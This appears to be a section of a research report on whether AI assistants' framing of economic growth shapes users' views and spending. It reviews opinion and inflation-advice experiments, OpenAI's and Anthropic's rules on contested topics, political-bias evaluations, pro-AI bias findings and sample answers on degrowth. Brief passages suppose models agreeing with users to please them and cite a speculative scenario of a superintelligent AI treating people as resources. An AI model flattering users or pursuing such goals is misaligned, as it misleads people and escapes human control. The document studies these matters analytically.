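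## Whether ordinary AI answers change what people believe and do

An assistant's default view of growth matters more if it influences people who only wanted information. Most research on AI persuasion tests material meant to persuade, so it is weak evidence of how an answer affects a student who asks for a summary or a saver who asks for advice. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to ordinary use. In one, summaries of historical events slightly changed readers' opinions. In the other, a short conversation about inflation changed how people's expectations affected their spending. Neither experiment covered economic growth.

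### Summaries of a strike and a student protest

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour.

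The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three, all factually accurate. For the default version, they told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. After each summary, readers answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

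| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Groups with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | None |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | Conservatives |

The default version moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. A difference of 0.10, or 0.14 standard deviations, is what we would see if one reader in ten moved a single step, for example from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", and the rest did not move. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which is true only in that the average crossed 3.5.

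The effect of the default version is also less certain than the other results. It was significant for readers as a whole but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The groups may have been too small. If the four versions and three ideologies had equal numbers of readers, each group would have had about 160 people per version, too few to detect an effect of 0.10 reliably. But a further analysis found moderate support for no effect in any of the three groups. That is hard to reconcile with an overall effect, which should be roughly the average of the group effects. Perhaps the overall effect appeared because slightly more liberals happened to receive the default version. The evidence that the deliberately liberal version had an effect is firmer, since it moved all three groups by about the same amount.

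Whether GPT-4o's account counts as biased depends on the baseline, as it did for the chatbots that van der Ven's team questioned. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's account left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but not which account was closer to neutral. The researchers also looked beyond these two events and found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar ones, including anti-union protests, even without the instruction to act as an expert.

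The researchers asked for opinions immediately after each summary and report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within a day. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), senior author Daniel Karell says the modest effects could compound if someone often uses chatbots for facts. But readers might also get used to a framing after a few answers and stop changing their opinions in response. The experiment can't show which is true, because participants read only two summaries, once.

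Framing can affect purchases as well as opinions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. It attributes the difference to positive framing that the models added. Shopping is very different from economic policy, but no one had asked the models to promote the products.

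### Advice about inflation

Standard economic models predict that people's spending responds strongly to expected inflation, but real households respond much less. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, suspected that many people don't know how to act on their expectations. Higher inflation might be a reason to buy a car now or to pay down a mortgage, and someone who can't tell which may do neither.

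In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans, randomly divided into four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. In the trial's registration, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), they planned for 750 people each in the control group and one other group, and 1,250 in each of the remaining two.

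This design separates the effect of what people expect from the effect of the advice they get. The information changes expectations, so researchers can calculate how strongly expectations affect spending, which economists call the pass-through:

pass-through = change in spending caused by the information ÷ change in expected inflation caused by the information

They can then compare the pass-through with and without the AI conversation. Suppose, hypothetically, that the information lowers expected inflation by 2 percentage points in both groups. If people without the assistant cut their planned spending by 1% and people with it by 0.2%, the conversation has reduced the pass-through from 0.5 to 0.1.

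People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Actual spending can only change after a conversation ends, so the effect presumably outlasted the survey session, though this doesn't show that it lasted for months. People's uncertainty, accounts of inflation and understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

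Inflation can also be a good reason to buy sooner. If savings earn 3% and prices rise by 5%, $20,000 in the bank becomes $20,600 after a year, but a $20,000 car then costs $21,000. Someone who needs a car is better off buying it sooner. But if wages don't keep up with prices, the household is poorer and may have to spend less. The assistant's advice to cut back probably reflected the questions, since a person who asks about a tight budget wants to hear how to save money. Still, if millions of households followed it at once, businesses would sell less and some could lay off workers.

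### Acting on advice without understanding the theory

The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Shu and colleagues recorded opinions but not behaviour, and Gorodnichenko and Heil found changes in spending that a test of economic understanding would largely have missed.

Other research also suggests that advice can change what people do. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on property tax in which access to a chatbot raised the share of households that appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Since 78% of households with access started a conversation, the effect on users was about 12 percentage points, assuming that access made no difference to households that didn't start one. The conversations suggested that the chatbot helped people evaluate and act on available information,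 which fits the idea that households often have information but don't know what to do with it.

Investment advice is a clearer case of an assistant passing on an economic model. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found that following GPT-5.2's recommendations would bring people's behaviour closer to life-cycle theory, in which people plan saving and spending over their whole lives. They would hold more diversified share funds, reduce their shareholdings as they aged, and keep larger savings buffers. There is some evidence that real investors respond to such advice. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used trading records from an American investment platform and found that adopting an AI assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The investors chose whether to use the assistant,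 so some may already have been planning to diversify.

Most economists would call this an improvement. But an investor can follow the advice without hearing of life-cycle theory or the assumptions about future returns behind a savings plan. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $43,000 at an annual return of 5% after inflation, and to about $24,000 at 3%. The realistic return depends partly on how fast economies grow, so a retirement plan can contain a growth forecast that the user never sees.

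### What the experiments imply for growth

The history experiment suggests that even an accurate account of economic history could slightly change people's views of growth. For example, one summary of the decades after 1945 might emphasise rising wages and longer lives, while another might emphasise the rapid increase in oil use and pollution. A researcher could test this by giving readers a default AI summary, an encyclopaedia article, or a version written from a green growth or degrowth viewpoint, then asking their opinions on current policy. The effect might be larger than it was for strikes, because fewer people have firm opinions about degrowth. Its direction is hard to predict, because the liberal framing of a strike is poor evidence of how a model frames GDP.

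Such a test would need to measure more than agreement. All the versions in the history experiment described the same strike and the same protest, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant leaves out a position altogether. Researchers could ask readers to list the ways a rich country could cut its emissions, before and after reading an AI answer, to see whether the answer narrowed or widened the options they could think of. Asking again a month later would provide the missing evidence on how long any change lasts.

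The inflation experiment implies that even these questions could miss an effect. An official might approve a power station because of a forecast that assumes 2.6% growth, without changing their opinion of growth or knowing that the forecast depended on that assumption. A better test would be to give officials versions of the same forecast with different growth assumptions, ask them to decide whether to approve the power station, and then ask which growth rate the forecast had used.

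This also casts some doubt on disclosure as a remedy. If five minutes of conversation about inflation left people's understanding largely unchanged, a sentence stating the assumed growth rate might not do much either. Showing how the result differs under 1% and 2% growth would probably work better, because users can act on the difference without learning any theory. This is a guess that the same experiment could test.

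The assistant's advice to cut back was meant to help households manage their budgets and should not be treated as support for degrowth. A family that saves money on restaurants may later spend it on a flight.

### Comparing a model's influence with public deliberation

Influence can be appropriate. Someone who believed that no country had ever cut emissions while its economy grew should change their mind when an assistant shows them the data. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge influence without first deciding which opinions are correct, by comparing how people's views change after talking with a model to how views changed in deliberative polls.

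In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups. The participants discuss the proposals and question competing experts, then answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues regard the resulting changes in their answers as a reasonable standard because the participants have heard opposing views and had time to think.

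The researchers used 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and recorded their views before and after a conversation. Three-quarters were asked to discuss their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade. For each proposal, they calculated the average change in support, then checked whether the proposals that gained support in the conversations had also gained it in the polls.

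On the whole, they were. The relationship was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01), with no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the policies said the conversation had changed their views. Answers on the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a 0-to-10 scale, although some movement would happen whenever people answer the same question twice.

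The conversations did not bring people closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was almost unchanged after the AI conversations (+0.03 points), whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls on political proposals. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. One explanation the researchers suggest, but did not test, is that models agree with users more readily than fellow citizens do.

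The six models had similar effects. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets (p = 0.01), and that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. With 12 independent tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

A model can match the polls well across 65 proposals overall but poorly on a few of them. The method also compares patterns of change, so a model could match the polls perfectly while moving people much less or much more than deliberation did. Hewitt and colleagues themselves advise against training models to match the benchmark, partly because a model might sometimes have a better influence than a poll.

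For questions about growth, the choice of proposals is a more serious limitation. The benchmark includes 12 proposals on climate and energy, which call for eliminating emissions from fossil fuels or for expanding particular energy sources, such as solar, nuclear and hydrogen. None calls for using less energy, and none mentions growth. A model that never raised either idea could therefore match the polls very well.

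Organisers could hold a deliberative poll on whether rich countries should keep pursuing growth. Supporters of green growth, agrowth and degrowth would all need to help write the briefing and choose the experts. A well-run poll would show what informed citizens prefer, but not whether capital can replace nature. Those preferences could also vary by country. The polls and conversations in DeliberationBench involved only Americans, and Indians who deliberated just as carefully might reach a different conclusion about how much growth rich countries should give up.

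## What AI companies tell their models to do with contested subjects

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including on subjects where people disagree. These rules mostly require accuracy about facts and balance about political opinions. A model can meet both requirements and still assume that growth is desirable, because the main political parties usually share that assumption and few people would think of it as a factual claim.

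### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI sets out rules for its models in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values OpenAI chose. The two most relevant to questions about growth are honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and "human agency", which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

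*OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that under OpenAI's new rules, models should still be objective by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the rules.

The older wording of OpenAI's Model Spec remains a useful guide. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and calls them "philosophically and practically similar". His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, so a user can override them. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant was also meant to explain how much support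 each significant view has and give it attention in proportion, which protects against false balance, or treating a weak claim as the equal of a well-supported one.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on politically sensitive subjects, to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and generally not to volunteer political opinions.

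In a 2026 update on elections, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It does this partly through character training, which rewards answers that reflect traits the company has chosen. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* quotes one of these traits, which was to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

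### Applying the rules to a question about growth

Suppose a user in a rich country asks, "What should our government do about slow growth?" An assistant might recommend more research funding, easier planning rules and better training. This advice could be accurate, and politicians on the left and right could agree with it. But the assistant has accepted that slow growth is a problem, which supporters of agrowth and degrowth dispute.

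Neither company's rules clearly cover this case. Claude should give several perspectives where consensus is lacking, but it may not detect a dispute here because the question doesn't look controversial. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an update in August 2026 on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The premise here depends on a paradigm, but it isn't false or unsupported, since most governments and many economists accept it. Challenging it every time would also be tiresome for people who only want to know how to raise productivity.

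A user might instead ask whether growth should remain a goal. The model would then identify the dispute, but the two companies' rules could lead to different answers. A rule requiring equal depth would give degrowth as much space as green growth. A rule requiring attention in proportion to support would do much the same if the model used King and colleagues' survey of climate-policy researchers, in which the two had almost equal support. If the model used government policies instead, degrowth would get a sentence at most. Requiring reliable sources doesn't resolve this, because the IMF and the leading journal of ecological economics are both reliable by ordinary standards.

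The idea of an opinion spectrum causes a further problem, because positions on growth don't lie on one line. A supporter of agrowth, who would ignore GDP, isn't halfway between wanting more of it and wanting less. A model that sorts views into two ends and a middle could easily present agrowth as a call for moderate growth. In August 2025 OpenAI compared people's judgements of model answers with the rankings of a model told to apply the Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI noted that the Spec's line about requests from any point on the spectrum could be interpreted in many ways.

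OpenAI's value of human agency may suit the growth dispute better than its rule on objectivity. A model can leave out a position without breaking that rule, but the omission makes it harder for users to choose for themselves. It is uncertain whether models will apply the value this way. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

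Assistants increasingly remember their users, so rules about context matter too. The new Spec has guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. If the context shows that a user campaigns for a steady-state economy, a model can reasonably choose examples that will interest them, but it shouldn't change its account of the evidence. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since a job title alone changed three models' answers to the German survey.

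Developers can also override the default. OpenAI describes a chain of command in which its own instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Within OpenAI's limits, an energy company could therefore tell its assistant to assume 2% growth in every forecast, and an environmental group could tell its assistant to assume none. Both would have a legitimate reason, but users might never find out that the assistant had been given these instructions.

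### How the companies test for political bias

Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025. Fortune (2025) places it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", which helps to explain why the test is about left and right. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, according to eWeek's news report *Anthropic*. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Graders check whether both answers are equally detailed and engaged. They separately check whether the answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the model refuses.

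*Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. What counts as even-handed depends somewhat on the grader, since GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

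The paired design is a good way to catch a model that writes three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, and it doesn't require agreement on which side is right. But it measures only whether the model treats the two sides alike, so a model could score 100% while making the same assumption in both answers. If one prompt asks for the conservative plan to raise growth and the other asks for the liberal plan, two excellent essays would pass even if neither questioned the goal of raising growth.

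Adding growth as a topic would help little unless Anthropic reported its results separately. If the 1,350 pairs were spread evenly across the 150 topics, each topic would have nine. Failing all nine pairs on growth would lower a model's overall score by only 0.7 percentage points, too little to notice in a score of 94%. Comparing green growth, agrowth, degrowth and the steady state with one another would also take six kinds of pair instead of one.

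The trait about being neither conservative nor liberal could make a model less willing to mention limits to growth. Much of the support for degrowth comes from left-wing social movements, so a grader might see an answer that brings it up unprompted as liberal. An answer that takes growth for granted wouldn't seem liberal or conservative. If Anthropic rewards answers by this standard, it is safer for the model to leave degrowth out. This is an inference from the wording of one trait, and other parts of the training may counteract the effect. Anthropic could check by comparing how often Claude mentions degrowth before and after character training.

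OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

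The 0.01% figure is a share of all ChatGPT answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. Covering only one side is the fault in either company's test that comes closest to omitting an economic paradigm. But the grader has to be able to identify the sides, and one that sorts views into liberal and conservative would have no basis for flagging the absence of an argument against growth.

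Both companies could test for this by asking ordinary questions that don't mention a position, such as the one about slow growth, and recording which goals and remedies the answers include. A paired test can't replace this, because a user who asks for the case for degrowth already knows about degrowth.

### Near the centre of Swedish politics

A study of the 2026 Swedish election has the same gap, although independent researchers ran it and it used far more realistic tasks than a questionnaire. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts in Swedish. They combined 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three framings:

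107 issues × 77 tasks × 3 framings × 6 models = 148,302 texts

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. Human coders had not yet finished checking its work. The researchers then scored each model between −2 and +2 on every issue and compared the scores on 97 issues with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

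Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the chatbots as tending toward the middle of Swedish politics. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. For example, it supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.2), while the other five averaged about zero.

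Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's answers with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own political views. Grok's developer, xAI, has published some of the model's instructions. In a version from July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This rule gives little guidance on growth, because both "growth must end" and "degrowth would impoverish people" could count as politically incorrect, depending on the audience.

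Being near the middle is a weaker finding than it sounds, because of how the researchers measured distance. The parties' positions were always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be:

distance = average strength of the party's positions

This value is 1 for a party that never takes a strong position and 2 for one that always does. The distances in the study also fell between 1 and 2, from 1.45 to 1.92. A mostly neutral model such as GPT will therefore tend to be closest to the parties that take the fewest strong positions, whether or not it agrees with them.

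The framing that the researchers call neutral also favours agreement. One of their examples asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most writers would take as a request for the case in favour. This probably helps explain why no model wrote mainly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The length limit may also have contributed, since the researchers kept texts that it cut off, and writers often leave objections until last.

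None of the 107 issues is about whether growth should be a goal. The closest is a proposal to shorten working hours, which supporters of degrowth favour, as do many trade unionists who want growth to continue. A model's texts could support taxes on meat and flights, oppose weaker climate targets, and still all assume that the economy should keep growing.

The source of the issues makes this gap likely. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 of them from three online voter guides, which ask people about policies and tell them which party they agree with most. A question that nearly every party answers the same way is useless for this, so the guides' designers have good reason to leave it out. A test built from these guides will therefore usually miss assumptions the parties share. To find those, researchers have to look elsewhere, for example in disputes between academic schools or in the policies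 of countries with different party systems.

The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar study in the US, where all the models leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that the difference reflects the political context, since Sweden is generally further to the left on taxes and welfare. The same answer could therefore be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the US. But in both countries, governments of the left and the right have pursued growth for decades, so a model that stays near the centre will probably favour it too, however balanced it is on everything else.

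### The argument from company interest

O'Neill and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the wording of any rules. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that there is also an economic alignment problem, because the companies that develop AI compete for profit and market dominance in an economy whose goal is growth. If that economy doesn't serve human wellbeing and the environment, they write, AI developed within it is unlikely to serve them either, and developers would in effect be training it to pursue exponential growth.

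Their starkest conclusion is that a future superintelligent AI that had learned to value endless growth could treat people as resources for its own expansion. They propose satisficing instead, which means meeting several separate thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. Their example is economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", in which resource use is high enough to meet everyone's needs and low enough to stay within planetary boundaries. Exceeding one threshold does not make up for missing another, so more income cannot compensate for a damaged climate. This position is close to strong sustainability.

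A company that wants higher profits has a reason to train models that customers will pay for, but not necessarily models that value GDP. Its customers may include environmental ministries and campaign groups as well as banks, and it could lose some of them if its assistant dismissed their views. The profit motive might equally lead a company to make its assistant agree with whatever each user believes about growth, which would be a serious fault but not a bias towards growth.

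The solution O'Neill and colleagues propose would also conflict with the companies' rules on balance. Raworth's thresholds can be useful for someone who accepts them, but a model trained to steer everyone into the Doughnut would have a paradigm built in, just as much as one trained to maximise GDP. O'Neill and colleagues would probably reply that a model can't avoid having a paradigm. If so, the question is who should choose it, and they favour democratic control of AI over leaving the choice to companies.

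They do not test the claim on models' answers. The strong form of the claim, that current models put growth above other goals, is hard to reconcile with the first version of Chupilkin's experiment, though less so with the revision. A weaker form, that models take growth for granted unless asked about it, could still be correct.

### Models that favour AI

If companies' interests influence their models, the effect should be easiest to find where those interests are most direct. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether 11 models favour AI. They used 100 prompts that did not mention AI to ask the models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups.

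AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every study and start-up list, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. These figures don't show that the models recommended AI too often, because nobody knows the correct rate. AI was booming, and the prompts asked for the best or most promising options "right now". Trabelsi and colleagues accept this and call the result prominence rather than bias.

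The researchers looked for bias in two tasks with recorded answers. In one, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs. The researchers matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state and industry. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. In the other task, they overestimated the number of degrees and certificates awarded by AI programmes about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. Every model erred in the same direction in both tasks.

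A further experiment changed only the job title. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, while AI jobs in the matched pairs actually had salaries 2.7% higher:

excess = 1.102 ÷ 1.027 − 1 = about 7%

This is convincing evidence that the title alone affects the estimates. It is less certain that the estimates are too high, because the recorded figures are prevailing wages, the standard rates for an occupation and area that American employers of some foreign workers must at least match. Jobs in the same occupation have similar prevailing wages almost by definition. If employers pay AI specialists well above the standard rate, some of the apparent excess could be an accurate guess about actual pay. The result for degrees doesn't have this problem.

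Trabelsi and colleagues offer several explanations. Much of the text that models learn from associates AI with growth and innovation. Companies tell their models that they are AI assistants, and post-training may reward answers that sound ambitious. Newer models also learn from text that older ones wrote, which could reinforce the pattern. None of these explanations requires a company to have promoted AI deliberately, and the first would apply even to a developer without a commercial product.

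The study therefore supports part of the argument from company interest, because it shows that models can give numbers that look neutral but favour the industry that makes them. None of the political tests would detect this, because enthusiasm for AI isn't limited to one party. A growth rate in a forecast could favour one side in the same way. But the study provides no evidence that company interest caused the bias, and a model can overestimate AI salaries without assuming that GDP should rise.

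Researchers could test these explanations. If companies' interests caused the bias, models should favour their own maker's products over rivals', and the bias should increase during post-training, when companies have the most control. General enthusiasm would instead benefit all AI companies alike. To study assumptions about growth, researchers could compare companies' models with those from universities and non-profit institutes. If the non-commercial models assumed growth just as often, commercial interest would be an unlikely cause.

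O'Neill and colleagues could still reply that universities train their models on text from the same growth-oriented economy. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim much harder to test, because every model comes from such an economy. It is easier to describe which answers from the models would count against the claim. If models regularly mentioned limits to growth when asked ordinary policy questions, and used growth rates close to the best forecasts without favouring high ones, there would be little inherited preference left to explain.

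## Should rich countries stop pursuing growth? One question answered in five ways

An assistant asked directly whether rich countries should stop pursuing growth can't overlook the dispute, but it still has to decide whose answer to give. The five sample answers in this section follow different policies. None contains a false statement, yet they would leave readers with quite different impressions.

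### Reporting the mainstream view

> No. Most governments and mainstream economists want rich countries to keep growing, because growth raises incomes and helps pay for public services and clean technology. They would reduce environmental damage through carbon prices, regulation and research. Dozens of countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew.

A user can take in this answer quickly and act on it. There is also a reasonable case for relying on an established school. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the theories, values, instruments and techniques that a scientific community shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought scientists make progress in normal times only if they are strongly committed to their paradigm and don't abandon it at every anomaly. Mainstream economists have worked for decades on questions such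 as how a carbon price affects emissions, and an assistant has good reason to trust them on those.

The word "No" is a problem because it turns a report of who wants growth into a verdict. Kuhn argued that no rules determine how much an unsolved puzzle matters, either on its own or compared with other puzzles. A mainstream economist may treat slow productivity growth as the central problem and rising material use as a side issue, while an ecological economist does the reverse. Counting mainstream economists won't show which group has the right priorities. It would be worse for an assistant to drop the attribution and simply call growth desirable. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls this "validation via false consensus", which means presenting a partisan view as common sense without evidence that people generally accept it.

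A defender of the mainstream answer could reply that Kuhn didn't think all paradigms were equally good. *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* points out that he insisted "incommensurable" does not mean "incomparable", and that scientists can share values but apply them differently. Mainstream and ecological economists presumably both want accurate forecasts, so the falling cost of solar panels counts in favour of the mainstream view of substitution. This is a good reason to put the mainstream view first and explain it, but not to leave out the others. Kuhn was also writing about science, and accurate forecasts can't settle whether people in rich countries should consume more, because that is partly a question about how to live.

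### Giving each side equal space

Supporters of green growth want rich countries to keep growing, with carbon prices and regulation to cut emissions faster. They argue that growth pays for clean technology and public services, and that dozens of countries have already cut emissions while growing. Supporters of degrowth argue that emissions are falling too slowly and that world material use is still rising. They want rich countries to plan a fair reduction in production and consumption, and would protect people with shorter working hours and guaranteed basic services.

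There is fairly strong evidence that people on opposite sides accept this format. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They define a neutral answer by the approval it receives from each side. They first discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. From those that remain, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

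gap = |approval on one side − approval on the other|

Suppose green growth and degrowth supporters give one answer average scores of 0.80 and 0.40, a second 0.66 and 0.64, and a third 0.50 and 0.50. The third has no gap, but both groups prefer the second, so the second is the neutral answer. In the study, the answers that were most often the neutral choice had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side.

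People can approve of an inaccurate answer, though, and the researchers deliberately chose questions about values. Equal space can create false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces to journalists who apply the two-sides rule to facts as well as opinions. If the degrowth paragraph contained the false claim that no country had ever cut emissions while growing, the matching length would make the error more persuasive. The format also encourages an assistant to look for exactly two sides. The sample answer leaves out agrowth, whose supporters could dislike it even if the two groups it mentions approved of it equally. Stray and colleagues' proposed method can include a third group, but only if someone thinks to ask that group.

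The evidence on false balance in models is mixed. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about established science while a simulated user expressed doubt. On climate change, none of them responded to the doubt by presenting the science as one view among several. Llama 3.1 used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. But its statements of fact weakened over five turns of increasing pressure, and on vaccines its rebuttals of myths weakened even in a single exchange. Cheon excluded questions about values from the main results, so those results don't show how the models would handle questions about growth.

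Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too ready to give several views in another study, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). Fisher, Appel and colleagues asked it questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights that they thought a model should answer directly, and it gave several viewpoints 69% of the time. GPT-4o answered 65% of the same questions directly. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and human checks on a sample reached only 75% agreement.

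An assistant therefore needs a way to tell which parts of an answer to balance. In *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?*, the philosopher of education Michael Hand (2025) restates his long-standing rule that teachers should present a matter impartially if, and only if, people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Otherwise they should guide pupils to the right answer. By this standard, an assistant should say outright that some countries have cut emissions while growing, but stay impartial on whether rich countries should stop pursuing growth.

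Hand's distinction depends on what the teacher intends, which is hard to apply to a model. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, asks what a teacher would do differently, and considers whether the difference is in which answers the teacher may mark wrong. That question works well for an assistant. The assistant should correct a student's essay that claims no country has achieved absolute decoupling, but if the essay concludes that rich countries should adopt degrowth, the assistant should check the reasoning and leave the conclusion to the student.

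Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy propose instead that teachers treat a political question impartially whenever it is contested in politics, for example on ballots or in legislatures, even if the evidence has settled it. This standard suits the subject of growth less well than Hand's, because it depends on what politicians disagree about. The human cause of climate change would count as an open question wherever a large party disputes it, but whether to pursue growth would barely qualify, because the main parties agree on it.

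A balanced answer can also give some views more space than others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for giving all the reasonable answers to a question. It counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people agree with it. It suggests avoiding false balance by stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

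### Weighting views by expert support

A survey in late 2021 covered researchers who had published on climate policy. An analysis of their answers put 45% in an "agrowth" group, 28% in a degrowth group and 27% in a green growth group. The agrowth group would ignore GDP and pursue welfare and environmental goals directly.

A user probably learns something new from this answer, and anyone can check it. It is also better than a literal version of what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Of 100 users who asked such a model about growth, 45 would hear the case for agrowth, 28 the case for degrowth and 27 the case for green growth. None would learn that the other cases existed. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but not for advising one person.

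The shares depend on which experts the assistant counts, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match. The assistant can address this by naming the group, as the sample answer does, and by adding that nearly half of the researchers came from the European Union and that mainstream economists would probably view growth more favourably.

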